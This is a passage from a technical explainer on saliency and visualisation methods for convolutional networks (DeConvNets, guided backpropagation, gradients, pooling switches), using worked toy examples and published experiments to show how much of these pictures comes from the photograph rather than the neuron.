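where ∇S(I) is the gradient at the current image and μ is the step size. The blank image from which Simonyan and colleagues start stands for the average photograph, because their network takes images with the training average subtracted. In their pre-images paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi run 300 steps, penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and shift the image at random between steps.

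Each update needs one backward pass to compute ∇S(I), and this pass resembles a DeConvNet. The gradient is the slope at one image, so it predicts the effect of a small change to that image. In a ReLU network, the prediction is exact until some mask or switch changes. After that, the weights in the sum are different and the old gradient no longer applies.

Activation maximisation deals with this by recomputing everything after each step. Suppose we start from image A, leave out the penalty, take steps of size 1 and keep pixel values between 0 and 5. The table compares taking steps along the gradient with taking steps along the DeConvNet picture.

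| Steps taken | Image, following the gradient | z | Image, following the DeConvNet | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 3, 3, 5, 4) | 1 | (0, 3, 3, 5, 4) | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 | (0, 4, 3, 5, 4) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 5, 4, 4, 4) | 5 | (0, 5, 3, 5, 4) | 3 |

The first gradient step flattens the right side, and the ReLU there switches off. The second gradient is therefore (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0) instead of (−1, 1, 1, −1, 0), and one more step takes z to 5, the highest value it can reach. The DeConvNet also raises z at first, but z stops at 3 because pixels 1 and 2 have reached their limits and the picture never includes the rise on the right.

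The result also depends on the starting image. Both paths in the table end with a rise between pixels 1 and 2 because image A had one there. Two gradient steps from the almost uniformly grey image (2, 2, 3, 2, 2) lead to (2, 0, 5, 2, 2), where z is also 5 but the rise is between pixels 2 and 3. Starting from noise or a blank image removes the photograph's influence on the layout, though which of several equally good patterns appears can still depend on chance.

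Activation maximisation's many steps provide two things that a single DeConvNet picture lacks. The masks and switches come from the new image rather than a photograph, and anyone can check the finished image's activation by running the network forward. Mahendran and Vedaldi say that a DeConvNet copies this geometric information, whereas activation maximisation has to infer it. Grün and colleagues put the two methods in separate classes for a related reason. A DeConvNet assigns contributions to the pixels of an existing image, while activation maximisation builds a new input. The analogy describes the computation fairly well, but it is misleading about what a viewer can learn from the result.

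### A step in the wrong direction

Even as a single step, the DeConvNet picture can point the wrong way. Consider a network with two pixels and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), z = h₁ − h₂

For the image (3, 5), h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 6 − 5 = 1, so z = 2. In the backward pass, h₁ receives a signal of +1 and h₂ a signal of −1. The backward ReLU deletes the −1, so the picture is (1, 0), which shows pixel 1 as the whole reason for the activation.

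If we follow the picture and raise pixel 1 to 3.1, h₁ rises to 3.1, but h₂ rises twice as fast, to 1.2, and z falls to 1.9. The gradient at (3, 5) is (−1, 1), which correctly shows that darkening pixel 1 and brightening pixel 2 would raise z. Pixel 2's brightness supports the neuron by holding h₂ down, but the DeConvNet leaves that pixel blank. Guided backpropagation gives the same wrong picture because both hidden units are active, so its mask blocks nothing.

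Taking more steps doesn't help. This network has no pooling, so the DeConvNet picture is (1, 0) for every image, and moving the image in that direction to (5, 5) lowers z to 0.

The example shows that adding a little of a DeConvNet picture to the photograph doesn't always increase the neuron's activation. It doesn't show how often this failure occurs in a trained network, where thousands of paths connect a pixel to a neuron and many of the errors may cancel. We can easily test any particular neuron by making this change to the photograph and running the network again.

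### Newer changes to the backward pass

Departing from the true gradient can help. In *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) argue that the true gradient is often a poor guide for activation maximisation. Their simplest example is a network that adds up ReLU(x) over all pixels, where pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The best image is all white, but any pixel that starts below zero has a gradient of zero, so gradient ascent never changes it.

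ProxyGrad, the method from Linse and colleagues, leaves the forward pass alone but changes the mask in the backward pass, multiplying the signal at inactive units by a small number, such as 0.075, instead of by zero. They tested it on the class logits of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, starting from noise and making every step the same length. With no smoothing of the image between steps, ProxyGrad reached an average activation of about 50 after 10 steps, compared with about 40 for the true gradient, and about 330 after 500 steps, compared with 300. Since the steps were equally long, the improvement must come from their direction. But when the multiplier was too large, at 0.3, an image meant to show a poncho filled up with something like animal faces.

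Satkiewicz and colleagues soften the mask in a more principled way, replacing each 0 or 1 with a number in between that estimates how often the unit would be active if the input varied a little. A unit far above zero passes nearly the whole signal, one at zero passes half, and one far below zero passes almost nothing. They also soften max-pooling, so that values close to the maximum receive part of the signal. With their default ReLU setting and ordinary pooling switches, the false rise between pixels 3 and 4 of image C would be about 5% as strong as in the DeConvNet's picture.

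Both methods pass some signal back through inactive units, as a DeConvNet does. Unlike a DeConvNet, they treat positive and negative signals alike, so the backward pass stays linear and keeps evidence against the neuron firing.

Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced the gradient with their softened version in four existing procedures, tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, and scored the results on five measures. Scores improved in 46 of 60 comparisons, got worse in seven and were inconclusive in seven. The clearest gains were in infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the change in the network's output when the image changes. Infidelity fell from 83.3 to 6.0 for ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18. When they used the softened gradient to alter photographs in ten steps towards the class "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that had contained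 no ostrich.

These results make it harder to dismiss a backward pass just because it isn't a derivative. They don't vindicate the DeConvNet, which was not among the methods compared. The experiments also cover only class scores, and Satkiewicz and colleagues leave neurons in hidden layers to future work. A weakness of their ascent method is that its maps for different classes were more alike than those from ordinary gradient ascent, which they attribute partly to features that classes share.

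Other work keeps the negative signals but stores them separately. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained ReLU network into two networks with no negative weights, and the difference between their outputs is the original output. A signal travelling back through either network can't change sign, so a backward ReLU would delete nothing. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reaches a similar separation by describing the backward pass as a two-player game in which the turn passes to the opponent at each negative weight. The gradient is then the difference between two maps, one for each player. For image A the maps are (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1, 0). The first marks the pixels that would raise z if they were brighter, including pixel 3, which the DeConvNet loses.

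Keeping more information doesn't always give a better score. Zimmermann and Loho measured what share of each map for the network VGG16 fell on the labelled object. Their split gradient scored 0.635, guided backpropagation 0.632, and a random map 0.425. Guided backpropagation was the best existing method on this measure, even though it deletes half of the evidence.

But a map can land on the object without showing what the network used. *Playing the Network Backward* reports an example in a vision transformer (an image network built on attention instead of convolution). The setting that concentrated the signal on the strongest paths put 0.711 of the map on the object, against 0.644 for the best older method. When the researchers removed each map's highest-ranked pixels, though, the class score stayed higher with this setting (7.48) than with the best older method (6.43), so the sharper map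 had picked out less of what the network relied on. The paper warns that sharper routing can remove evidence outside the object that the network used.

Some current work on models that combine images and text still discards negative values. *DEX-AR* (2026) keeps only the positive gradients of the attention weights. This raised the overlap between the map and the labelled region from 24.5% to 33.1% on the model LLaVA, but the gain was 2 points or less on two other models. DEX-AR clips a gradient after computing it, whereas a DeConvNet clips the signal at every ReLU on the way down. Clipping afterwards removes the negative values but leaves the positive ones correct, so it can't produce the false support for pixel 1 in the two-pixel network.

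## The case that the picture copies its layout from the image

At max-pooling layers, the DeConvNet and the gradient both use the switches. In their pre-images paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi object to this step in a DeConvNet on the grounds that the switches come from the photograph, so the method is "copying rather than inferring this geometric information". If they are right, the close match between the picture's outlines and the photograph's is weak evidence about the neuron, because the switches would put the outlines there anyway.

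Their own method for inverting a layer uses only the layer's output values, so any layout in the result must come from those values or from the method's general assumptions about what images look like.

### Two images with the same activation

Image A of the five-pixel network is (0, 3, 3, 5, 4). Moving its first jump one pixel to the right gives image B, (0, 0, 3, 5, 4).

| | Image A | Image B |
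|---|---|---|
| Pixels | (0, 3, 3, 5, 4) | (0, 0, 3, 5, 4) |
| Filter outputs after the ReLU | (3, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 3, 2, 0) |
| Pooled values | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Activation of z | 1 | 1 |
| Switches | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| DeConvNet picture | (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 1, 0, 0) |

The neuron z receives only the pooled values, which are the same for both images, so its activation and weights are also the same for both. The pictures differ because the left switch differs. Apart from contrast, these are the only two pictures z can have, since the backward ReLU always deletes the signal to the right-hand window and the left switch has two settings. A picture of z therefore contains one bit about where things are in the image, which comes from the left switch.

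Copied positions can also change the apparent shape of a pattern. The neuron that computes p₁ + p₂ has an activation of 5 for both images. Its picture for image A is (−1, 1, −1, 1, 0), which looks like two separate steps. For image B, the two copies of the filter overlap and cancel at pixel 3, so the picture is (0, −1, 0, 1, 0), which looks like a single gradual rise. Someone who saw only these pictures might think the neuron had found two different patterns, although its inputs were the same for both images.

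Switches can move parts of a picture much further in real networks. The layer sizes that Mahendran and Vedaldi list for AlexNet imply that a switch can move a part by up to 8 pixels in the first pooling layer, 16 in the second and 32 in the last. If the picture shows a dog's face, the distance between the eyes and the nose matches that in the photograph. The picture alone doesn't show whether the neuron responds only to that distance or to many others as well.

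### How much of an image the switches contain

In *Tunnel Effect in CNNs*, De La Roche Saint Andre, Rieger and colleagues trained networks to rebuild photographs from switches alone. An encoder with three blocks, each ending in 2 by 2 max-pooling, processed the photograph, and a decoder with three mirrored blocks was trained to reproduce it. A layer between them had all its incoming weights set to zero, so the decoder started from the same constants for every photograph, and the switches were its only information about the image.

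The experiments used 40,000 ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. Some encoders kept their random initial weights, while others first learned to classify the photographs. Training the decoder never changed the encoder, because no gradient can pass through the switch positions.

A switch in a 2 by 2 window has four possible settings, so it holds 2 bits. In the smallest networks, the switches hold 1.75 bits per pixel in each colour channel, compared with 8 bits in the original photograph. The table gives root-mean-square errors on test images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

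| Feature maps in the three blocks | Bits per pixel in each colour channel | Error, random encoder | Error, pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 1.75 | 0.1464 | 0.1545 |
| 16, 16, 16 | 3.5 | 0.1210 | 0.1156 |
| 32, 32, 32 | 7 | 0.0922 | 0.0950 |
| 24, 48, 96 | 7 | 0.0876 | 0.0915 |
| 48, 96, 192 | 14 | 0.0718 | not reported |

On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the error falls from about 37 levels in the first row to about 18 in the last. The switches take up more space than the photograph in the last network but less in the smaller networks, which still preserved edges well.

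Positions alone can hold so much information because each switch records the result of a comparison. In image A, the left switch shows that the rise from pixel 1 to pixel 2 is at least as large as the rise from pixel 2 to pixel 3 (or that neither is a rise). The smallest network makes 43,008 such comparisons for each photograph, using different filters at every location, and few natural images will satisfy them all.

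The small networks produced dull colours, and De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. One possible reason is that a switch records which value was largest but not how large it was. If the layers add no constants, doubling an image's contrast leaves every switch unchanged. The decoder then has to estimate the contrast, and training it to minimise squared error favours estimates near the average.

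Pretraining the encoder increased the error for five of the six sizes compared. So even an untrained encoder's switches can describe the photograph.

This result undercuts a conclusion that Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016) drew from similar decoders in *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*. Their decoders received a layer's activations as well as the switches, and reconstructed images almost perfectly from every layer of AlexNet, even from the 1,000 class logits. They compared these with decoders that used fixed switches, which put every value at the same place in its window. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) had already trained fixed-switch decoders for AlexNet in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, and their reconstructions lost more of the photograph's details at higher layers. Zhang and colleagues concluded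 that the activations preserve nearly all the information in an image except for fine positional detail.

De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues reply that the switches alone hold enough information to rebuild the image, so the experiment doesn't show that the activations preserved it. This seems right, since a photograph at AlexNet's input size has about 155,000 values, and it is hard to believe that 1,000 class logits hold nearly all of its detail. Zhang and colleagues also found that their decoder for VGG-16 could rebuild screenshots of text, depth maps and cartoons, and took this as evidence that the high-level features suit other kinds of image. The switches could explain that result too. Combining the switches from one photograph with the activations from another would show which of the two the decoder relies on.

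These decoders differ from a DeConvNet because they learned their filters to rebuild photographs, while a DeConvNet has to reuse the classifier's filters. A DeConvNet also follows the signal from one neuron, so some switches never affect the result, like the right-hand switch in z's picture. The decoders show how much layout is available to copy, but they don't measure how much of it a DeConvNet displays.

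### Changing and removing the switches

Zeiler and Fergus themselves published an early experiment on this question in their 2013 paper on stochastic pooling. Stochastic pooling chooses a position in each window at random, with probability proportional to its activation. If a window contains activations of 3 and 1, the 3 has a 75% chance of being chosen. Zeiler and Fergus ran a photograph of a horse through a three-layer network and used the chosen positions as switches on the way back to the image.

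The picture contained many of the photograph's edges with ordinary max-pooling, but had no discernible structure with average pooling, which doesn't select a position. Sixteen pictures made with stochastic pooling resembled the max-pooling picture, with small local distortions that changed from one sample to the next. Zeiler and Fergus then made every position in a window equally likely to be selected, regardless of its activation. Almost all of the horse's structure disappeared, especially when they did this in the lower layers.

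The pictures clearly depend on the pooling positions, but changing the positions in the experiment also changed the activations, because the position chosen in the forward pass determines which value the next layer receives. The pictures also started from the third layer's feature maps as a whole, not from one neuron, and the paper's description of the backward pass doesn't mention a backward ReLU.

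Springenberg and colleagues came closer to testing the DeConvNet itself. Their network shrinks its feature maps by moving some filters in steps of 2 instead of using pooling layers, so a DeConvNet has no switches to use. The network was about as accurate as AlexNet on ImageNet. After training, they replaced the steps with 2 by 2 max-pooling to record switches, and compared the methods with and without switches.

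For neurons in the highest layers, the DeConvNet failed completely without switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without them, and Springenberg and colleagues suggest that the ReLU masks take over their role. They acknowledge that the DeConvNet may have done worse because the network was trained without pooling. As a control, they used CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet that was trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures than the DeConvNet. Dosovitskiy and Brox cite this work as showing that the switches are crucial for a DeConvNet.

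In the first three layers, however, Springenberg and colleagues obtained clear patterns without a photograph. Their explanation is that a neuron in a low layer tolerates little variation, so a single pattern can describe what activates it. A neuron in a high layer responds to many arrangements, and no single picture fits them all. The neuron z is a small example of this problem. Without a switch, the DeConvNet could put z's rise at one fixed position and miss the other, or it could average the two pictures into (−½, 0, ½, 0, 0), a blurred version of both.

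### Visible edges and the information behind them

In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi report one experiment in which the switches seem to matter little and another in which they matter a great deal. The first compares eight backward passes, one for each combination of three choices: whether to use the switches or put every value at the centre of its pooling window, whether to apply the ReLU mask, and whether to apply the backward ReLU. The table lists what each combination takes from the forward pass, apart from the choice of neuron.

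| Rule at the ReLU | Unpooling by switches | Unpooling to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and backward ReLU | Switches and masks (guided backpropagation) | Masks |
| Backward ReLU only | Switches (DeConvNet) | Nothing |
| Mask only | Switches and masks (gradient) | Masks |
| Neither | Switches | Nothing |

They used all eight to visualise the most active neuron in the last pooling layer for a photograph of a trilobite. They call the network AlexNet in the text but VGG-16 in the figure's caption. They found that the backward ReLU was necessary for recovering the edges, and that using switches instead of the centre made the pictures only slightly clearer. They described the result of combining centred unpooling, masks and the backward ReLU as "arguably crisper than the DeConvNet result", even though it used no switches. They ranked the backward ReLU first for sharpness, the masks second and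 the switches third. The ranking is tentative because the published comparison covers only one photograph, judged by eye.

For the other experiment, they trained decoders by Dosovitskiy and Brox's method but also gave them switches, masks or both. If the reconstruction error with masks alone is set at 100, their results work out as follows:

| Extra information for the decoder | Relative error |
|---|---|
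| Masks | 100 |
| Switches | 64 |
| Switches and masks | 54 |

Switches alone gave an error 36% lower than masks alone. With both, the error was 15% lower than with switches alone and 46% lower than with masks alone. The number of bits doesn't explain the advantage of switches, because the switch for a 2 by 2 window holds only 2 bits, while the masks of its four units can hold up to 4. Mahendran and Vedaldi don't report the error for a decoder with neither, so the figures don't show how much each kind of information adds to the layer's output.

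These results are compatible because a picture can be sharp while carrying little information about the photograph. A backward pass with the backward ReLU and centred unpooling uses the photograph only to choose the neuron, so it would produce the same picture for any other photograph in which that neuron was the most active. Even sharp edges in that picture can't be copies of the trilobite's edges.

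The backward ReLU controls polarity, meaning which side of an edge is dark and which is light. A negative signal adds an inverted copy of a filter to the picture. For z and image A, the gradient shows brightness falling between pixels 3 and 4, where it rises in the image. In a deep network, upright and inverted copies can land on the same edge and partly cancel, which may be why the gradient looks fuzzy. The backward ReLU removes the negative signals, so the last step adds only upright copies. If a filter matched the image, its copy then has the dark and light sides the right way round.

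Guided backpropagation uses both masks and switches to put the copies in the right places, so it can lose the switches with little visible harm. A DeConvNet has only switches, so it may still need them even though they came third in the ranking. Springenberg and colleagues' results indicate that it does need them in high layers.

### The comparison with Fourier phase

Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the information in switches and masks to phase in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of striped patterns. Each pattern has an amplitude, which is the contrast of its stripes, and a phase, which determines where the light stripes fall. If the stripes repeat every 8 pixels, changing the phase by a quarter of a cycle moves them by 2 pixels, and changing it by half a cycle moves them by 4 pixels, which swaps light and dark.

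If we replace all the amplitudes with random numbers but keep the phases, the image still shows its original edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi started the backward pass of a DeConvNet or guided backpropagation from random positive values instead of a single neuron, and found that the output looked rather like such an image. In this analogy, the switches supply the position, the backward ReLU helps to restore the polarity, and the starting values correspond to the amplitudes.

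The analogy helps explain how a picture can have convincing outlines even if the strengths behind them are arbitrary, but it is inexact. A Fourier transform's phases and amplitudes together determine the image exactly, while the pooled values and switches do not. For example, (10, 13, 13, 15, 14) has the same pooled values and switches as image A. Amplitudes and phases can also vary independently, whereas a switch depends on the sizes of the activations because it records which one is largest.

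### When copied positions are legitimate

Zeiler and Fergus copied the positions on purpose. They say the switches put values in appropriate locations, "preserving the structure of the stimulus". Whether this is a fault depends on what the picture is used for.

A picture meant to show what in an image caused the activation should take the position from that image. In image A, raising pixel 1 from 0 to 1 shrinks the jump and lowers z from 1 to 0. The same change to image B has no effect on z, because the jump there is between pixels 2 and 3. The DeConvNet pictures reflect this difference, with −1 at pixel 1 for image A and 0 for image B. A method that inferred the position from z alone would draw the same picture for both images and be wrong about at least one.

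Some evidence from real networks also suggests that the copied positions fall on parts of the image that matter. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues used DeConvNet pictures to rank 9-by-9-pixel regions of an image. They replaced the 100 highest-ranked regions with random pixels, one region at a time, and measured how far the score of the predicted class fell. On 5,040 images from each of three collections, the score fell further with the DeConvNet's ranking than with a random ranking or a ranking by the size of the gradient. However, they measured class scores, not the activations of hidden neurons. A random ranking is also easy to beat, since any method that ranks objects above empty background should do better.

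The defence is limited even on the question of cause, because a switch records where one feature map was strongest within a window, regardless of which higher neuron the researcher wants to visualise. A picture can therefore have accurate positions and still reveal little about the chosen neuron. This is why Mahendran and Vedaldi also tried changing the neuron while keeping the switches fixed.

The position of a pattern in a single picture is no evidence of which images activate a neuron most strongly, but several pictures can help. A viewer who saw the pictures for images A and B together could correctly guess that z responds to a rise in either place. Zeiler and Fergus's nine pictures for each feature map can help in the same way, if the photographs happen to include the relevant variations.

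### Networks with little or no max-pooling

A network with no max-pooling has no switches, so each neuron's DeConvNet picture is the same for every image, apart from its contrast. Samek and colleagues demonstrated this with a handwritten-digit classifier that had no pooling layers. When the digit in the image was slightly rotated, the DeConvNet picture did not rotate with it, but the picture from layer-wise relevance propagation did. That method divides the class score among the pixels using the activations in every layer.

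A fixed picture can't show what in a particular image caused an activation. Its layout also can't come from a photograph, so any structure it has must come from the network. In low layers, it may therefore describe the neuron more directly than an ordinary DeConvNet picture does, as the clear patterns in the first three layers of Springenberg and colleagues' network suggest. In high layers, it is likely to be unrecognisable.

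Many later networks fall between these cases. ResNet50, for example, has a single max-pooling layer, close to the image. Above that layer, the DeConvNet's signal from a given neuron is the same for every photograph, apart from its strength. The switches can then move each part of the signal by at most 4 pixels, but many of these small shifts together can line up with the photograph's edges across the whole image. In the tunnel-effect networks with equal numbers of feature maps in each block, the first pooling layer accounts for 76% of the switch information. Nie and colleagues found that adding one max-pooling layer to a small network with random weights turned the DeConvNet's output from noise into a recognisable picture.

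A researcher can check for copying in any network by making one neuron's DeConvNet picture from two different photographs, matching the pictures' contrast and comparing them. Any remaining differences came from the switches. Guided backpropagation doesn't need max-pooling because it uses ReLU masks taken from the photograph, but those masks may also copy from the photograph.

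## Why networks with random weights still give recognisable pictures

Even an untrained network can produce pictures that resemble the photograph. Nie and colleagues filled VGG-16 with random weights and ran a photograph of a tabby cat through it. The DeConvNet and guided backpropagation both produced a picture of the cat, down to its fine detail, while the gradient gave only noise. A network with random weights has not learned to detect cats or anything else, so the cat in the picture can't reflect a learned preference. To find out where the picture comes from, Nie and colleagues analysed a much smaller network.

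### A small random network

The small network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs class logits. (Nie and colleagues call it a three-layer network because they count the input as a layer.) Every weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

The convolutional layer has N filters with p weights each. Write wᵢ for the i-th filter and yⱼ for the j-th patch of the image, both as lists of p numbers. The product wᵢ·yⱼ is the filter's output for that patch. A hidden unit fires if this product is positive, and a class logit is a weighted sum of all the hidden units:

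f = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·yⱼ)

Guided backpropagation is the easiest method to analyse. A signal of 1 starts at the logit and reaches each hidden unit as vᵢⱼ. If vᵢⱼ is positive and the unit fired, the signal passes through and adds the unit's filter wᵢ, scaled by vᵢⱼ, to patch j. Otherwise it is blocked. Patch j therefore receives the sum of max(vᵢⱼ, 0) wᵢ over all the filters that fired on it.

### Why the filters that fire add up to the patch

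A filter and a patch can be treated as vectors in p dimensions. The filter is then the sum of one part along the patch and another at right angles to it. Only the part along the patch affects whether the filter fires. The part at right angles is equally likely to point either way, so it averages to zero over many firing filters. The part along the patch is positive in every filter that fires, so it remains in the average.

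What remains is the direction of the patch. Counting each silent filter as zero, the average over all filters is

(c/√2π) · y/‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch's arrow. This is about 0.4c times the patch, rescaled to length 1.

Eight filters with two weights each are enough to show this: (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, 2), (−2, 1) and the same four with their signs reversed.

| Patch | Filters that fire | Their sum |
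|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, 2), (2, −1) | (4, 4) |
| (0, 3) | (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, 2), (−2, 1) | (0, 6) |
| (3, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, −1), (1, −2) | (6, 0) |

For the first two patches, the sum points in exactly the same direction as the patch. For (3, 1), it is 18 degrees off because eight filters cover the possible directions only coarsely. More filters would reduce the error.

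The sum doesn't depend on the patch's length, since (1, 1) and (10, 10) make the same filters fire. Nie and colleagues prove in their first theorem that guided backpropagation approximately returns the image, but they assume that all patches have the same length. Without that assumption, an evenly dim area comes out as bright as an evenly bright one. The picture is then the image with much of the difference in strength between regions removed.

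### What the backward ReLU adds

The gradient uses the same ReLU mask as guided backpropagation, so it sums copies of the same filters. But it also keeps the negative upper weights, which contribute sign-flipped copies. Because the upper weights average zero and are independent of the filters, the copies cancel on average and leave only random fluctuations.

Suppose the patch is again (1, 1), and the logit gives a weight of +1 to (2, 1) and (−1, 2) and a weight of −1 to (1, 2) and (2, −1). The gradient is (−2, 2), which is at right angles to the patch. The backward ReLU removes the two negative signals and leaves (2, 1) + (−1, 2) = (1, 3), which is closer to the patch's direction.

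If the first layer has no bias terms, a filter fires only when its dot product with the image patch is positive. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that fired, using positive multipliers, so the result also has a positive dot product with the patch. This holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so some resemblance to the photograph is built into the method.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) analysed an even simpler network, which applies one random 3 by 3 filter and a ReLU, then sums the outputs. Even the plain gradient shows the image's edges here. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it fire, and that pattern stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge. Every upper weight is +1, so nothing cancels. The result fits the explanation that mixed signs in the upper layer, rather than random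 filters, turn the gradient to noise.

### How many filters are enough

Nie and colleagues estimate that, ignoring some other factors, it takes about p/ε² filters to keep the error in the average filter below ε, where p is the number of weights in each filter. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so the formula gives 2,700 filters for an error of 0.1, though they describe the requirement as on the order of 1,000. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the average filter has a length of 0.4, so an error of 0.1 is a quarter of that length.

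The estimate is an upper bound, and a recognisable picture needs far fewer filters. The paper's experiment used 7 by 7 colour filters, which have 147 weights, so the same formula gives an estimate of nearly 15,000 filters, but the cat was recognisable with 256. This is probably partly because the patches overlap. With a stride of 2, each pixel away from the border lies in 9 to 16 patches, and adding up their contributions averages out more of the noise.

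The more weights each filter has, the more filters must be averaged to recover the image. In a fully connected network, each hidden neuron has a weight for every pixel value, about 150,000 for this photograph. With 4,096 hidden neurons, all three methods gave noise. Nie and colleagues then shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and increased the hidden layer to 70,000 neurons. Guided backpropagation improved but still did worse than in a convolutional network with 64 filters. So the backward ReLU and small filters together recover the image, and neither depends on training.

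### Why the DeConvNet needs max-pooling

A DeConvNet applies the backward ReLU but not the mask. Without pooling, it adds up copies of all the filters with positive upper weights, whether or not they fired. The filters that did not fire point away from the patch and cancel the ones that did, just as the eight filters in the example add up to zero. The second theorem of Nie and colleagues therefore predicts noise for both the DeConvNet and the gradient.

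The proof for the DeConvNet is shorter. Without switches, its picture is the same for every image except for contrast, so it can't resemble any particular image, whatever the weights are. This matches the experiment, where only guided backpropagation showed the cat in the random network without pooling.

Max-pooling brings the image back because its switches keep the signal away from most silent units, much as the mask does. The ReLU has already set silent units to zero, so a switch can point to a silent unit only if the whole window is silent. If each unit in a 2 by 2 window fired half the time, independently of the others, this would happen in one window out of 16. Neighbouring patches overlap, so their units tend to fire together and the real figure is higher. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer, the DeConvNet's noise became a recognisable cat, and the results of the other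 two methods stayed the same.

The switches are an imperfect substitute. In a silent window, the DeConvNet still adds a filter that doesn't match the image, which is how the false rise got into the picture of image C. A switch also selects only one unit, even when several fire. In the 2 by 2 example, two units fire on average, so fewer than half of the firing units would get a signal. Adding filters can't remove either error. Nie and colleagues suggest this may explain the odd texture-like patterns in DeConvNet pictures.

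Their derivation assumes that a unit is selected if and only if it fires, which is too strong given these numbers. But recovering the image depends mainly on half of this assumption, that selected units have usually fired. Leaving out some units that fired loses good copies without adding bad ones.

### Deeper random networks

In a deeper network, the signal from the upper layers replaces vᵢⱼ. Nie and colleagues argue that in a random network this signal still behaves like independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. The same averaging then takes place in the first layer, so depth should make little difference, and results from the random VGG-16 confirm this.

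One step in this argument is weak because it ignores the influence that a single weight has on whether its own unit fires. That influence is tiny, but in the first theorem it adds up over many filters to recover the patch. Applying the first theorem one layer higher would therefore give a signal that partly follows the activations, not pure noise. The conclusion still holds. If the signal at each unit were proportional to its activation, the average copy would be c²y/2, which is again the patch, this time with its length intact.

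A ResNet50 with random weights gave similar pictures, but with a grid-like texture. Nie and colleagues suspect that the texture comes from the network's skip connections, which carry values past some of the layers. It could also come from transposed filters overlapping unevenly as they move in steps of more than one pixel.

The published proofs also contain small errors. Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt, who later tested these methods, for finding an error in the proof of the first theorem. The corrected proof still gives the silent filters random values at right angles to the patch, although the mask sets those values to zero. The random values average zero, so the theorem still holds. The proof of the second theorem overstates the variance of the noise by a factor of two, which affects only the contrast.

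### What changes with training

Training makes the weights depend on one another, so the theorems no longer apply. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues argue only for partial recovery, and they do so in two steps.

In the convolutional layers, trained filters cover only some of the possible directions. Many first-layer filters detect edges, for example, so a patch without an edge may make none of them fire. Nie and colleagues call the regions where no filter fires "dead zones", and patches that fall into them drop out of the picture. This matches their observation that the trained VGG-16's pictures had lost part of the photograph, while the random network's pictures kept all of it.

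The second step is less convincing. Nie and colleagues plotted the weights of two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found nearly the same bell-shaped histogram for both, and inferred that all the neurons in the layer have almost the same picture. But a histogram shows how many weights have each value, not which inputs they belong to. In the five-pixel network, p₁ − p₂ and p₂ − p₁ have the same histogram of weights, one +1 and one −1, yet their DeConvNet pictures cover different pixels. With thousands of inputs, such differences may well average out, but the histograms don't show that. Comparing the pictures directly is a better test, and they also did this across class logits.

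They tested how training affects the picture by loading only some of VGG-16's trained weights, and published the results for guided backpropagation. As they loaded more convolutional layers, starting from the image, more of the background disappeared. Once they reached the fifth and last block of convolutional layers, loading the remaining layers changed almost nothing. They also tried randomising a single layer of the trained network. A random first layer made the picture blurry, a random layer in the third block left it clean but with much of the background, and one in the fifth block left it clean without the background. The trained weights therefore shape the picture mostly through the early layers.

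Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, included the DeConvNet itself in a similar test. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and used 200 photographs to measure how similar the pictures stayed to those from the fully trained networks. The DeConvNet was among the methods whose pictures were insensitive to the weights of the later layers.

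In an earlier test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, another image classifier, block by block from the top. They reported that guided backpropagation's pictures didn't change at all, even when every weight was random. Sixt and colleagues traced part of this result to a bug in the code, which kept the pictures identical when the early layers changed. With the bug fixed, the result no longer conflicts with the blurry picture that Nie and colleagues got from a random first layer.

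The dead zones also have some indirect support. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of a layer's input patch a fitted decoder can recover from the layer's output in nine ImageNet networks. When they adjusted random filters to fire as rarely as the trained ones, the decoder recovered less of the patch, as we would expect if filters lose information when they don't fire. But giving the random filters the main directions of the trained weights improved recovery in 11 of 13 models (some trained on smaller images), so training doesn't simply make a layer discard more. These decoders are also trained to reconstruct patches, and a DeConvNet is not.

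### What a recognisable picture proves

If a DeConvNet picture of a neuron in a high layer looks like a cat, that is no evidence that the neuron learned to detect cats, because the same photograph would give a recognisable cat with random weights. A neuron in a random network does respond more strongly to some images than others, but the cat in the picture comes from the photograph.

Training on meaningless labels doesn't remove the resemblance either. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation's pictures changed, but they still marked most of the digit as relevant and would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels were shuffled.

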